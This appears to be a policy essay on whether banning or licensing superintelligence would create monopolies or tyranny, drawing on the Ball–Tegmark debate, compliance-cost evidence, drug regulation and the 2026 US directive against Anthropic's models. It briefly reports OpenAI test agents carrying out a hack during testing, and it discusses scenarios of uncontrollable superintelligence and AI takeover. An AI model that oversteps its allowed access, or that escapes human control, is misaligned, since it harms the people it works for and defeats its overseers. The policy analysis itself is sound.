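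Allowing only authorised groups to build superintelligence does not require giving one group a monopoly. A legislature can issue five licences as easily as one. It may have reasons to prefer one, since a single site is easier to guard against thieves and a single team has nobody to race. But a legislature that feared tyranny more than theft could license several groups instead.

Licensing five laboratories isn't enough by itself to protect outsiders, though. Ball used the word "cartel", and a cartel has several members. If the laboratories all belonged to the same government, or shared every discovery and agreed who could use the results, outsiders would face something very like a single developer. Outsiders are protected when the laboratories have different owners and can expose or outbid one another.

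The regulator would also have considerable power over the companies it licensed. Carlsmith is not very worried about this within one country, because governments already decide which new technologies may go ahead. The comparison with aircraft is somewhat weak here, because an AI inspector who received a model's parameters could copy and run the model, while an aviation inspector can't copy a plane by examining it. To keep approval separate from control, inspectors would have to test models on the developer's premises without taking copies.

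Carlsmith accepts Ball's worry in other cases. He thinks a restriction becomes dangerous when governments merge development into one project, or when one country gains overwhelming military power and uses it to enforce the rules. He also thinks the separation is much harder to maintain between rival states, which have no neutral approver they both trust.

### From monopoly to tyranny

Even if a government rejected all this and gave one state laboratory the exclusive right to build superintelligence, several other things would have to go wrong before anyone could use it to rule the country.

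For the leaders of the authorised laboratory to seize power, the laboratory must first build superintelligence, and they must be able to control it. If Aguirre is right that superintelligent agents can't be controlled, the result will be a different kind of disaster. The leaders must then get the system out of its test environment, or at least use it for something besides safety research. An isolated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can study a system without being able to run a million copies of it. Staff who notice the misuse must keep quiet, and inspectors must miss or ignore it. Judges and legislators must fail to stop the plot, and the army must either obey the plotters or have handed so much of its work to AI that soldiers' obedience no longer matters.

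The safeguards on a state laboratory may not work independently of one another. A president who appoints the laboratory's director may also appoint the chief inspector and the head of the army, so a single person could weaken all three. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing more of what they do, and writing expiry dates into their powers. An expiry date on the laboratory's exclusive right would force its leaders to ask for an extension in public. That date would have to be separate from any expiry date on the ban, or the laboratory's monopoly would end only when everyone else was free to build as well.

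Ball's distrust of governments has grown since the debate. In an essay titled *2023* for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that he had publicly opposed some of the American government's actions against the AI industry, and that these actions confirmed many of his early fears. Officials who misuse the powers they have now might well misuse larger ones. But they could also misuse private companies' most capable systems if they could force the companies to hand over those systems.

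### The missing third option

Ball's critics complained that he was comparing the ban with a poor alternative. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had endorsed Ball's objections. Mowshowitz understood both men to be offering only two choices: building superintelligence soon after it became possible, or creating a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He thought other choices existed, and that people could oppose the rush to build without having picked one. *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line* repeats the complaint that critics of the ban demand a finished plan from anyone who opposes building superintelligence, though it credits Krishnan with asking some of the right questions.

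Scott Alexander similarly defended statements of principle, arguing that people first establish that many of them care about something and then work out how to achieve it. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about the form a ban would take. Tegmark compared the Statement with early demands to end child labour, whose supporters did not first define "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child labour law is far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. He preferred practical, gradual work.

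Ball described that work in more detail in the debate, and it does amount to a third option. Courts would make AI companies pay for harm they caused through recklessness or gross negligence. Governments would guard the physical points where AI could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for pathogens. Technical standards would follow as engineers gained experience, and some would later become law. Nobody would need a government's permission to develop a model. OpenAI has since published similar principles in *Introducing AI Futures*, which says that collective action against serious risks should be "as narrow and modest as possible" and that law should avoid centralising power where it can.

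None of this would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Ball conceded that lawsuits are useless after human extinction and a poor remedy for any disaster that costs more than the company is worth. He relied partly on the companies, expecting them to withhold a model that might overthrow the government and to call the authorities. Tegmark replied that a company might not know what its model could do.

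Alexander asked why Ball's version of a ban would be worse than doing nothing. Ball and Tegmark's disagreement about probability largely explains this. Ball put the chance that AI systems would take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if regulation stayed as it was. Suppose a ban removed all of this risk but added a 1% chance of tyranny, and the two outcomes were equally bad. The ban would then add about a hundred times as much risk as it removed if Ball's estimate is right, but remove more than ninety times as much as it added if Tegmark's is.

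This sum leaves out tyranny that arises without a ban, which Ball considers possible. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, he imagines companies whose AI systems outperform people at nearly everything. Their owners leave the machines in charge because human involvement only slows the business down. One possible result, he writes, is that a small number of people "hold extraordinary power and wealth". The sum should therefore use the amount by which a particular ban would raise or lower the chance of tyranny, but neither man estimated it.

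Ball adapted that essay from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026, and a hostile review of the lecture used his old argument against him. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, Ball wanted the industry to stop creating systems that could end human control. He would restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, using agreements and incentives because an outright ban might drive the work underground. The reviewer concluded that this would create a government-run monopoly. This opponent's summary may be unfair, but if it is roughly accurate, Ball now faces the same question he put to Tegmark about who would belong to the trusted few.

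### Forbidding superintelligence and keeping the tools

Tegmark would stop only the attempt to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. He told Ball that he sees two directions for AI, whereas people in Washington often see only a choice between more AI and less. Companies could keep building tools that people control, such as driverless cars or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He is content with the usual method of learning from accidents and lawsuits for these tools.

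In Aguirre's more specific version, as Carlsmith describes it, developers would give up systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and build "tool AI" instead. AlphaFold is extremely capable at one task and doesn't carry out projects of its own. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but mostly acts only when instructed. Aguirre objects to systems that can do nearly any intellectual work and also act on their own for long periods.

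If this worked, it would answer much of Ball's argument. Dozens of companies could keep competing to sell tools, and no authorised group would be needed for the products most people use. But this approach would not reduce the high costs or the shortage of chips that already favour a few large firms. Carlsmith also expects developers to lose more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes, although he agrees that narrower and less autonomous systems could provide many of them.

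Ball doubts that a statute can describe the forbidden system. He asked Tegmark to imagine an AI called GPT-7 that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and compressed a century of progress in some sciences into five or ten years. It writes code and reasons about law better than any person, and it speeds up AI research. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and feared that a ban would forbid it, even though he did not consider it inherently dangerous.

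Whether a ban would forbid Ball's AI depends on the wording. The AI might fall short of the Statement's definition if people were still better at, say, running a company or negotiating a treaty. The Sanders–Casar bill has a much lower threshold and would almost certainly forbid the same system. Under Aguirre's proposal, the answer would depend on how much the AI did without instructions, which a developer could increase after approval by adding a simple program that prompts the model to continue.

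A ban on development has to apply before the system exists, which adds to the difficulty. Officials can't test a model that nobody has trained, so they must judge it by something they can measure in advance, such as the computing power its developer plans to use, or by the scores of earlier models. Tegmark mentioned a definition of artificial general intelligence that he had worked on with Dan Hendrycks and others, by which GPT-4 was 27% of the way there and GPT-5 was 57%. That scale measures the distance to human ability, so it would have to be extended before legislators could use it to define where superintelligence begins.

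Tegmark answered in the debate that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban, and remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself.

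He also thought the list would grow. AI is so general that its regulator would need either a very wide remit or a very narrow one, and he expected politicians to choose the wide one. Unions and threatened businesses would demand that a model cause no job losses, and might block one that was safe and useful. A narrow remit worried him less. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but he wouldn't worry much about the results, and he expected the justices to clear GPT-7 unanimously.

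Tegmark agreed that a regulator with too many aims could go wrong, and proposed starting with one light requirement: a good quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the government. Someone would still have to decide what counted as a good case. In proposing its own capability thresholds, OpenAI admits that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". An official with that discretion could favour one company over another, so a rejected developer should at least be able to demand written reasons and appeal to a court.

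### One system under four rules

Suppose four companies in one country sell models of similar quality. One designs a successor that it expects to be superintelligent. Its engineers believe the design is safe, but they can't be confident until they have trained a large part of it. The table shows what Ball's argument implies under four possible laws.

| Law | Does a ban end when safety is shown? | Must someone build to show it? | Who may build? | Is there a monopoly? | How could tyranny follow? |
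|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | No | Perhaps, but nobody may | Nobody | No | Through a secret project or abuse of police powers |
| Conditional ban with one state laboratory | Yes | Probably, at least in part | The state laboratory | Yes | Through failed checks on the laboratory and the government |
| Conditional ban with several licensed laboratories | Yes | Probably, at least in part | Each licensed laboratory | Not by law | Through collusion, a runaway leader or a corrupt regulator |
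| Safety standards without a ban | There is no ban to end | Probably, for each large advance | Any company that meets the standards | Only if the market produces one | Through a dominant company or a corrupt regulator |

Under the permanent ban, the company shelves its design. Ball's argument then gets no further than its first step, although the police still need enough power to make sure the design stays shelved.

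If there is one state laboratory, every step of the argument up to the monopoly holds. The company either sells its design to the government or loses its engineers to it. Ball described this arrangement. How dangerous it is depends on the checks that would have to fail before the monopoly became a tyranny.

If the government licenses several laboratories, a company applies for permission to train its design in stages while its rivals work on theirs. Nobody may build without permission, as Ball rightly says, but no single group starts with a monopoly. Under standards without a ban, the company submits its safety case and goes ahead if the case passes. The difference between these two laws could be small in practice, because a standard that no company can meet has the same effect as a ban.

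Under either law, the regulator could create a monopoly by accident. If AI progress speeds up sharply as capability rises, the first company approved may be far ahead by the time its rivals are approved. A six-month delay over one rival's paperwork might then determine which company dominates the industry. The regulator could reduce this risk by approving only small advances and letting other qualified companies reach each level before any company moves to the next. Users would wait longer for better systems, and the leading company would complain, with some justification, that its slower rivals were holding it back.

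## Whether licensing protects the largest firms

Licensing may favour the companies that already lead, even if the government licenses several laboratories. Large companies can afford to meet a regulator's demands more easily than small ones. Once officials can forbid a product, every business with something to gain or lose has a reason to lobby them.

How much a licence costs depends on what it covers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a strict version called approval regulation. A developer would need permission to train a model, to publish its weights (the trained parameters) and to let other companies' software use it over the internet. Before development began, the developer would have to argue that the model would be safe. Mark and Scher take the idea of official review at each stage from drug regulation, and the idea of separate permits for building and operating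 from nuclear regulation. A developer would need engineers to run the tests, lawyers to prepare the applications and enough money to keep operating while it waited for decisions.

### The cost of compliance

If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $70 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.03% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. That could eliminate the small company's profit but would barely affect the large one's. High training costs already favour large companies in the same way, so a flat compliance cost would add to an existing advantage.

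Comparing compliance costs with revenue can overstate the burden on a start-up funded by investors. If it raises $2 billion and spends half on training, compliance adds 2% to its training costs, and investors willing to fund the training are unlikely to leave over the addition.

The burden is much heavier for a company that can build a good model cheaply. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. A $20 million compliance bill would be more than 20 times that. A flat cost would therefore be hardest on the low-cost challengers that do the most to bring prices down.

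Waiting for approval can cost a company more than the paperwork. A start-up that spends $10 million a month on staff and computers will spend $60 million during a six-month review and may have nothing else to sell, while a large company can keep selling last year's model.

Legislators can exempt small developers, which reverses the advantage because only large companies then pay. If the exemption ends at $500 million in revenue, a company just above that threshold pays 4% of its revenue, which is noticeable but which it can probably afford. A law could also phase the duties in as revenue rises, so that no company has a reason to stay just below the threshold.

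Exemptions based on training compute are harder to get right. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover small firms, as they come to use as much compute as the leading firms use now. Fixed thresholds can also miss powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If the computing needed for language models fell as fast, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched seven years later with about 2 × 10^24, and a rule that covered the first model might not cover the second. Ball adds that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

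Ball would regulate companies instead of models, so that the rules covered everything a leading developer built, including systems it used only internally. Developers update their models almost weekly, so if every update needed its own approval, a company would need about 50 approvals a year. But a list of regulated companies could become a list of companies that customers trust, and Ball acknowledges that his approach also risks regulatory capture.

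An exemption based on compute helps small firms that build weaker models, but a firm loses it just as it becomes a serious rival to the leaders. An exemption based on revenue protects that rival, but it would also cover a start-up with billions of dollars from investors, no customers and a model as dangerous as Google's.

### Lobbying for a veto

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why companies might welcome regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often by getting the state to keep newcomers out. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out rivals and raises the price of AI by $10 a year for 100 million customers. If five licensed companies share the extra $1 billion equally, each gets $200 million a year and can afford to lobby heavily for the rule, while a customer who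 would save only $10 has little reason to lobby against it.

Economists call a regulator "captured" when it starts serving the companies it regulates instead of the public. Ball uses this idea to argue against a central AI regulator, but he doesn't think capture requires bribery. Officials meet the same company staff week after week and know less about the technology than those staff do, which makes it hard not to defer to them. This could be a particular problem in AI, where governments struggle to hire experts and need the companies' cooperation to study the latest systems.

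Ball worries less about AI companies than about everyone else. He writes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. But AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an opinion piece, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied to make developers get licences. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their post that such lobbying "can be seen as regulatory capture". A company might sincerely believe that its own product is dangerous and still benefit when newcomers need permission, so its motives don't show whether the rule is good.

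Ball expects more pressure from industries that AI threatens, as he did in his debate with Tegmark. A single regulator would give law, medicine, finance, education and the media one place to apply it. They might demand, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. He cites a Nevada bill with such a requirement.

Such a rule would protect lawyers or doctors from AI, but it wouldn't obviously protect the largest AI company from its rivals. A big developer could pay for the reviewers more easily, so the problem of fixed costs applies here too. Otherwise, this part of Ball's argument is about slower adoption of AI. He also objects that a regulator would make decisions that belong to elected legislators, who should have to choose openly between consumers and threatened professions. This worry about political power would remain even if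 many AI developers were competing.

Ball's alternative is private regulatory bodies that a government authorises and supervises. A developer could choose one and submit to its standards in return for protection from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Nobody would need permission to build. Because several bodies would compete, no official would have a veto over the industry. Ball also thinks private bodies would be better funded than government agencies. He points to the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties support its work, but Congress has left it short of money and with outdated computers.

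A private body that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage bonds from the banks that paid them. Ball's plan includes safeguards against private bodies lowering their standards in the same way to win business. But even a voluntary scheme could favour large firms. If joining costs $20 million, a large firm can get legal protection for a tiny share of its revenue, while a start-up that can't afford to join has no such protection against lawsuits.

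### Limits on who may hold advanced AI

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, went further and argued that licensing would concentrate power even if officials were honest. Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper on regulating frontier AI, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google.

Howard argued that a general-purpose model can do almost anything, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A developer required to give that guarantee can only keep the model to itself and sell access to a restricted service. Its own staff can still study the weights, retrain the model and use it to build a better one, while customers can't and fall further behind. He warned that the licensing board, which decides who else may have a model that good, could become the most powerful group in the world.

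Part of this gap exists without licensing, since OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights secret when no law required it to. Licensing widens the gap if it stops other companies from building equally good models or publishing their weights. Howard also estimated that a company could join the leaders by spending about $100 million, which many large corporations could afford. If he was right, a board that approved every competent applicant would leave plenty of competitors. His fear of a tiny elite would come true only if the board rejected most of those applicants or costs rose well beyond his estimate.

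Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development, because he thinks a model can't do harm until somebody uses it. The July 2026 hack by OpenAI's test agents is hard to square with this view, since it happened during testing, with no customer involved. Rules on use can also be expensive. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so. If 100,000 businesses each spent $10,000 a year assessing the AI they used, the total would be $1 billion, compared with $200 million if ten frontier developers each spent $20 million. Rules on use spare small developers, but organizations that use AI, such as small hospitals, may have to pay for compliance.

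In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that having fewer developers would reduce competition and leave many products relying on the same few models. A flaw in one of those models could affect all the products that use it at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the licensed companies' own researchers could examine the best models closely, so outsiders would find fewer flaws.

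They concede that if future AI is superintelligence, limiting who holds it seems an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" step, because governments could watch a handful of developers. They also admit that competition and open models might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their case against licensing therefore relies heavily on their forecast that AI will spread and cause change slowly, as electricity did. A supporter of the Statement on Superintelligence could accept everything they say about competition and still want licences for the most dangerous systems.

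Narayanan and Kapoor have become more doubtful about how much time such limits can gain. In their newsletter post, they allowed for a few years at most. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay that the institute also published, they say that the public can already get capabilities no more than a few months behind the frontier. To keep those capabilities from the public, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones, and it would need continuing authority over what companies could release.

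Open-weight models give customers an alternative to the leading companies. A licence that covered these models would remove that alternative, so it would protect the leaders more than a licence that exempted open-weight models. Two laws with the same tests and fees could therefore have very different effects on competition.

### Europe's data protection law

The best-known evidence that regulation can help large technology firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since 25 May 2018 it has made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU.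 They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

A large vendor can lose business and still gain market share. Suppose one vendor has 60 customers and its small rivals have 40 between them. If the large vendor loses 5% of its customers and the rivals lose 25% of theirs, it has 57 and they have 30, so its share rises from 60% to about 66%.

Johnson and colleagues suggested two reasons for this in slides presenting an earlier version. Larger vendors have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. The second reason would matter even if compliance cost nothing, since a website that has to drop some vendors will keep the best ones. The increase in concentration came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and from the growing relative share of those that Facebook and Google own. According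 to Johnson and colleagues, it did not come from the consent pop-ups that became the law's most visible result.

Johnson and colleagues also report that by the end of 2018 vendor use had returned to its earlier level, and so had competition, except in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely. Websites may have overreacted at first and relaxed when few penalties followed. If so, the lasting effect in advertising is the better guide to what happens when a regulator intends to enforce a rule.

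Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). They tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Websites cut their contacts with outside technology providers, and even websites that the law did not cover did so. All providers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share.

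Neither study is about licensing. The GDPR let vendors trade without prior approval, and the researchers observed which existing services websites chose, not whether start-ups entered the market. The findings apply best to the customers of AI companies. A hospital that might be sued over a bad AI diagnosis would probably choose a famous supplier, just as websites kept Google. An exemption for small developers wouldn't do much to change that choice, and could even hurt them, because the hospital might distrust a model that no regulator had checked.

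The effect's short duration is only partly reassuring. Six months of extra concentration did little lasting damage in most of the web services market, but a six-month lead could matter far more if AI systems were speeding up AI research.

### A drug regulator for AI

Max Tegmark's preferred model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the debate that Shapira hosted, he proposed that AI companies measure the harms and benefits of their systems, as drug companies do in clinical trials, and present the evidence to independent experts with no money at stake. The experts would decide whether the product was good for the American people. He expected this to change what companies compete for. Leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% of their budgets on safety, he said. Drug companies spend far more on trials because they make their money by being the first to meet the standard, he argued.

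Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said that it caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The FDA counted 17 affected babies in the United States, so his figure is wrong by a factor of thousands. The usual worldwide estimate is somewhat more than 10,000. The drug was never approved for sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety from 1960 onwards, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. The American cases came from trial samples the company had given doctors and from pills people had obtained abroad.

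The true story supports Tegmark's case better than his version does. He described a disaster that regulation should have prevented, but an official with a veto did prevent most of it. The story also suggests where an AI regulator might fail. American law in 1960 controlled the sale of new drugs but let companies hand out experimental pills quite freely. A regulator that examined AI models only before release would leave a similar gap, because a developer could already be using an unapproved model for its own research.

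Ball said the FDA needs deep reform because it judges drugs by average results in large groups of patients. That suited an age when doctors thought of cancer as one disease. Researchers now know that one patient's cancer differs from another's and may need a personal treatment, which no large trial can test. But the system is hard to change, partly because many people make a living running the trials. An AI regulator could lock in today's methods in the same way. If it designed its tests for huge models that stay the same after training, a company with a smaller model that kept learning might never qualify.

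He also doubted that such a regime would cover everything it was meant to. He said a company called Lumina released genetically engineered bacteria, meant to prevent cavities, without going through the FDA because the law treats them as a probiotic. Companies with good lawyers are best placed to find exceptions like this.

Thalidomide led Congress to pass a stricter drug law in 1962. The law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and it gave the FDA more control over trials. Sam Peltzman found in a 1973 paper that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the law passed. Lacy Glenn Thomas compared American companies with British ones in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990). He found that small American firms became much less productive at research, while the largest lost little productivity and gained sales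 because they had fewer competitors.

Thomas's finding is the closest evidence there is on whether a licence protects large firms, since it concerns a regulator that can keep a product off the market, but it applies only partly to AI. The expensive part of drug approval is the clinical trial, which can take years and require thousands of patients. Much AI testing is automated and takes days or weeks, though nobody knows what it would take to show that a superintelligent system was safe. The burden would also depend on what the regulator required developers to prove. The 1962 law required drug makers to prove benefit as well as safety. Tegmark's experts would also weigh benefits, but his fallback, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the government, seems closer to the older safety rule that Kelsey applied.

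The drug industry has not become a monopoly, which supports the view that licensing doesn't protect the largest firms. Dozens of companies compete, and small biotechnology firms discover many of the new medicines. The FDA usually waives its application fee of several million dollars for a small company's first product. But many of these small firms sell or license their discoveries to large ones, which can afford the final trials. Patents let them show a discovery to buyers without losing the rights to it. An AI start-up whose main asset is a trade secret is in a weaker position, and may have to sell the whole company to get its model approved.

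Aviation is a less comforting example because Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets, even though certification has not created a state monopoly. The main reason is that jets are expensive to design, though certification adds to the cost. Frontier AI is also expensive to develop, so a licensing system could end up with two or three companies even if the regulator never rejected an applicant. It would be difficult to tell how much the regulator had contributed to that.

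### Thresholds in current laws

The frontier AI laws that California, New York and the EU have passed are milder than anything Mark and Scher describe. They require developers to assess risks, publish information or report serious incidents, but not to get a regulator's permission before training a model. They still show how legislators treat small companies.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Who escapes them | How companies responded |
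|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties; everyone else is exempt | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Large frontier developers, by a revenue test like California's | Developers with less revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, while asking for a federal law |
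| The EU AI Act's rules for models with "systemic risk" | In general, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue | Developers of smaller models have lighter duties, and open-source ones have fewer still | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code of practice; Meta refused |

The main duties of all three laws would not apply to Falcon, the low-cost challenger in the earlier example. Its developer used 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Even if every chip had run at full speed the whole time, training would have taken about 6 × 10^23 operations, one-sixteenth of the EU's threshold.

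The EU and California treat start-ups differently. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In the EU it has the same main duties as Google. In California it has to publish some information about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to write and publish the full safety plan that the state requires of large developers. California's rule is better for competition, but it takes less account of what the model might do.

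The companies' positions are mixed evidence for the claim that large firms use regulation to shut out small ones. A stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that protected small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it in 2024, while Anthropic concluded that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed the costs. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, one of his complaints was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

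Some of the fiercest opposition to the EU's AI Act came from smaller European companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models during the 2023 negotiations. They presumably expected the rules to hurt them more than their American rivals, because fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. Mistral still signed the EU's code of practice for these models later.

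Support from large companies for the milder laws is weak evidence of capture. A law that exempts small developers can't raise their costs much, and OpenAI and Anthropic already published much of the information these laws require. They may have supported the laws to get one set of rules instead of several, or to prevent stricter ones. A company's support for a law also didn't mean that everyone there agreed with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

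A true licence for superintelligence couldn't copy California's revenue test. Legislators can let a start-up publish a shorter report, but they could hardly let it build a system they considered too dangerous for Google to build without permission. They would have to reduce the cost of applying instead. The regulator could charge fees in proportion to revenue, pay for the testing of a small company's first model and commit to deadlines, so that a start-up didn't run out of money while waiting.

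## Whether governments select developers even without a ban

Officials can influence which companies build advanced AI even when no law requires a licence. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that does not authorise mandatory licensing, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted. Ten days later, a private letter from his administration led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models from all customers.

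### The letter to Anthropic

In a letter received at 5:21 pm on 12 June, US officials ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It believed officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, but it considered those weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

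The government didn't publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for work that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but never one as broad as this.

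Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers on 1 July as part of an agreement, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The suspension had lasted 19 days. The lead in AI has passed from one company to another about every seven weeks, by Epoch AI's count, so a suspension of that length could take up much of the time a company's best model would have been in the lead.

It is hard to tell whether officials singled out Anthropic. The order was a safety measure that any company might have faced if Anthropic's models were unusually easy to misuse, but it gave rivals an advantage if their models had the same weaknesses. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could settle the matter by publishing the threat, the steps needed to remove it and how likely other models are to pose the same threat. Legion LegalTech, a start-up, sued the government over the order on 22 June, Lawfare reported.

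### The other means

The table lists the main ways an American government can favour a developer without banning anything.

| Means | How officials can favour a developer | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | They buy from one company and bar another | Contracting rules and lawsuits |
| Classification | They share research or test results only with an approved group | Free-speech law, if they try to silence private researchers |
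| Security clearances | They decide whose staff may do secret work | Internal appeals; judges rarely overrule a refusal |
| Export controls | They decide which foreigners a company may serve | The purposes of the law, and constitutional claims |
| Access to testing | They give some developers more help or faster reviews | Very little while testing is voluntary |
| Emergency powers | They direct scarce chips or computing power to chosen customers | The wording of the law and the need for a defence purpose |
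| Informal pressure | They hint at rewards or punishments | Free-speech law forbids some threats, but they are hard to prove |

Anthropic's case began with a dispute over procurement. In February 2026 the company wanted guarantees that the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) would not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Hours later OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military networks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026). OpenAI said it had secured the same restrictions in a different way.

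Trump described the dispute as a case of excessive private power. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and told every federal agency to stop using its products. His argument is serious, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But the government could have bought from someone else without labelling Anthropic a risk. Agencies also disagreed with one another. By June several were still using Anthropic's models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly kept its contract and respected the company's limits.

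Losing military customers did not ruin Anthropic, which had many others. A smaller company that relied on the military for most of its income might not have survived.

Emergency powers could affect the whole industry. The Defense Production Act lets a president put defence orders ahead of private contracts and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher think that, on a generous reading of the Act, the president could tell cloud companies to serve government-approved customers first. If chips were scarce, that could determine which developers trained the next generation of models. They doubt that the Act could support a general licensing scheme, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict them. But Joe Biden relied on it for his 2023 order on AI, and nobody had challenged that order in court by the time Trump revoked it.

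### Andreessen's account

The investor Marc Andreessen says Biden's officials had already planned to limit AI to a few companies. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that, in meetings that spring, officials described a small number of large companies under complete government control and told him "don't even start startups" (transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*). He made a similar claim to the journalist Bari Weiss the next month. The meetings helped persuade him to endorse Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

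MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, quotes a version of the account in which officials promised to wrap two or three companies in "a government cocoon" and protect them from competition. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, called the account true in March 2026, but he is a political ally, so his endorsement is not independent evidence of what officials said in 2024.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also attended meetings with the administration and other companies, but he rejected Andreessen's description, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Both men had something to gain, since OpenAI would probably have been one of the protected companies and Andreessen invests in start-ups. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds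 that Andreessen had sat on Meta's board for years while claiming to speak for "little tech".

Officials could also have been making a prediction that Andreessen heard as a threat. Many people in early 2024 expected training costs to eliminate all but a few developers, and an official who agreed might have advised against start-ups without intending to stop them. A promise to protect the survivors would be much worse, because it would mean using state power to stop newcomers who could afford to compete. Without notes or a recording, outsiders can't tell whether officials made a prediction or a promise. Biden left office in January 2025, so he had no chance to carry out any such plan.

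### Classified tests

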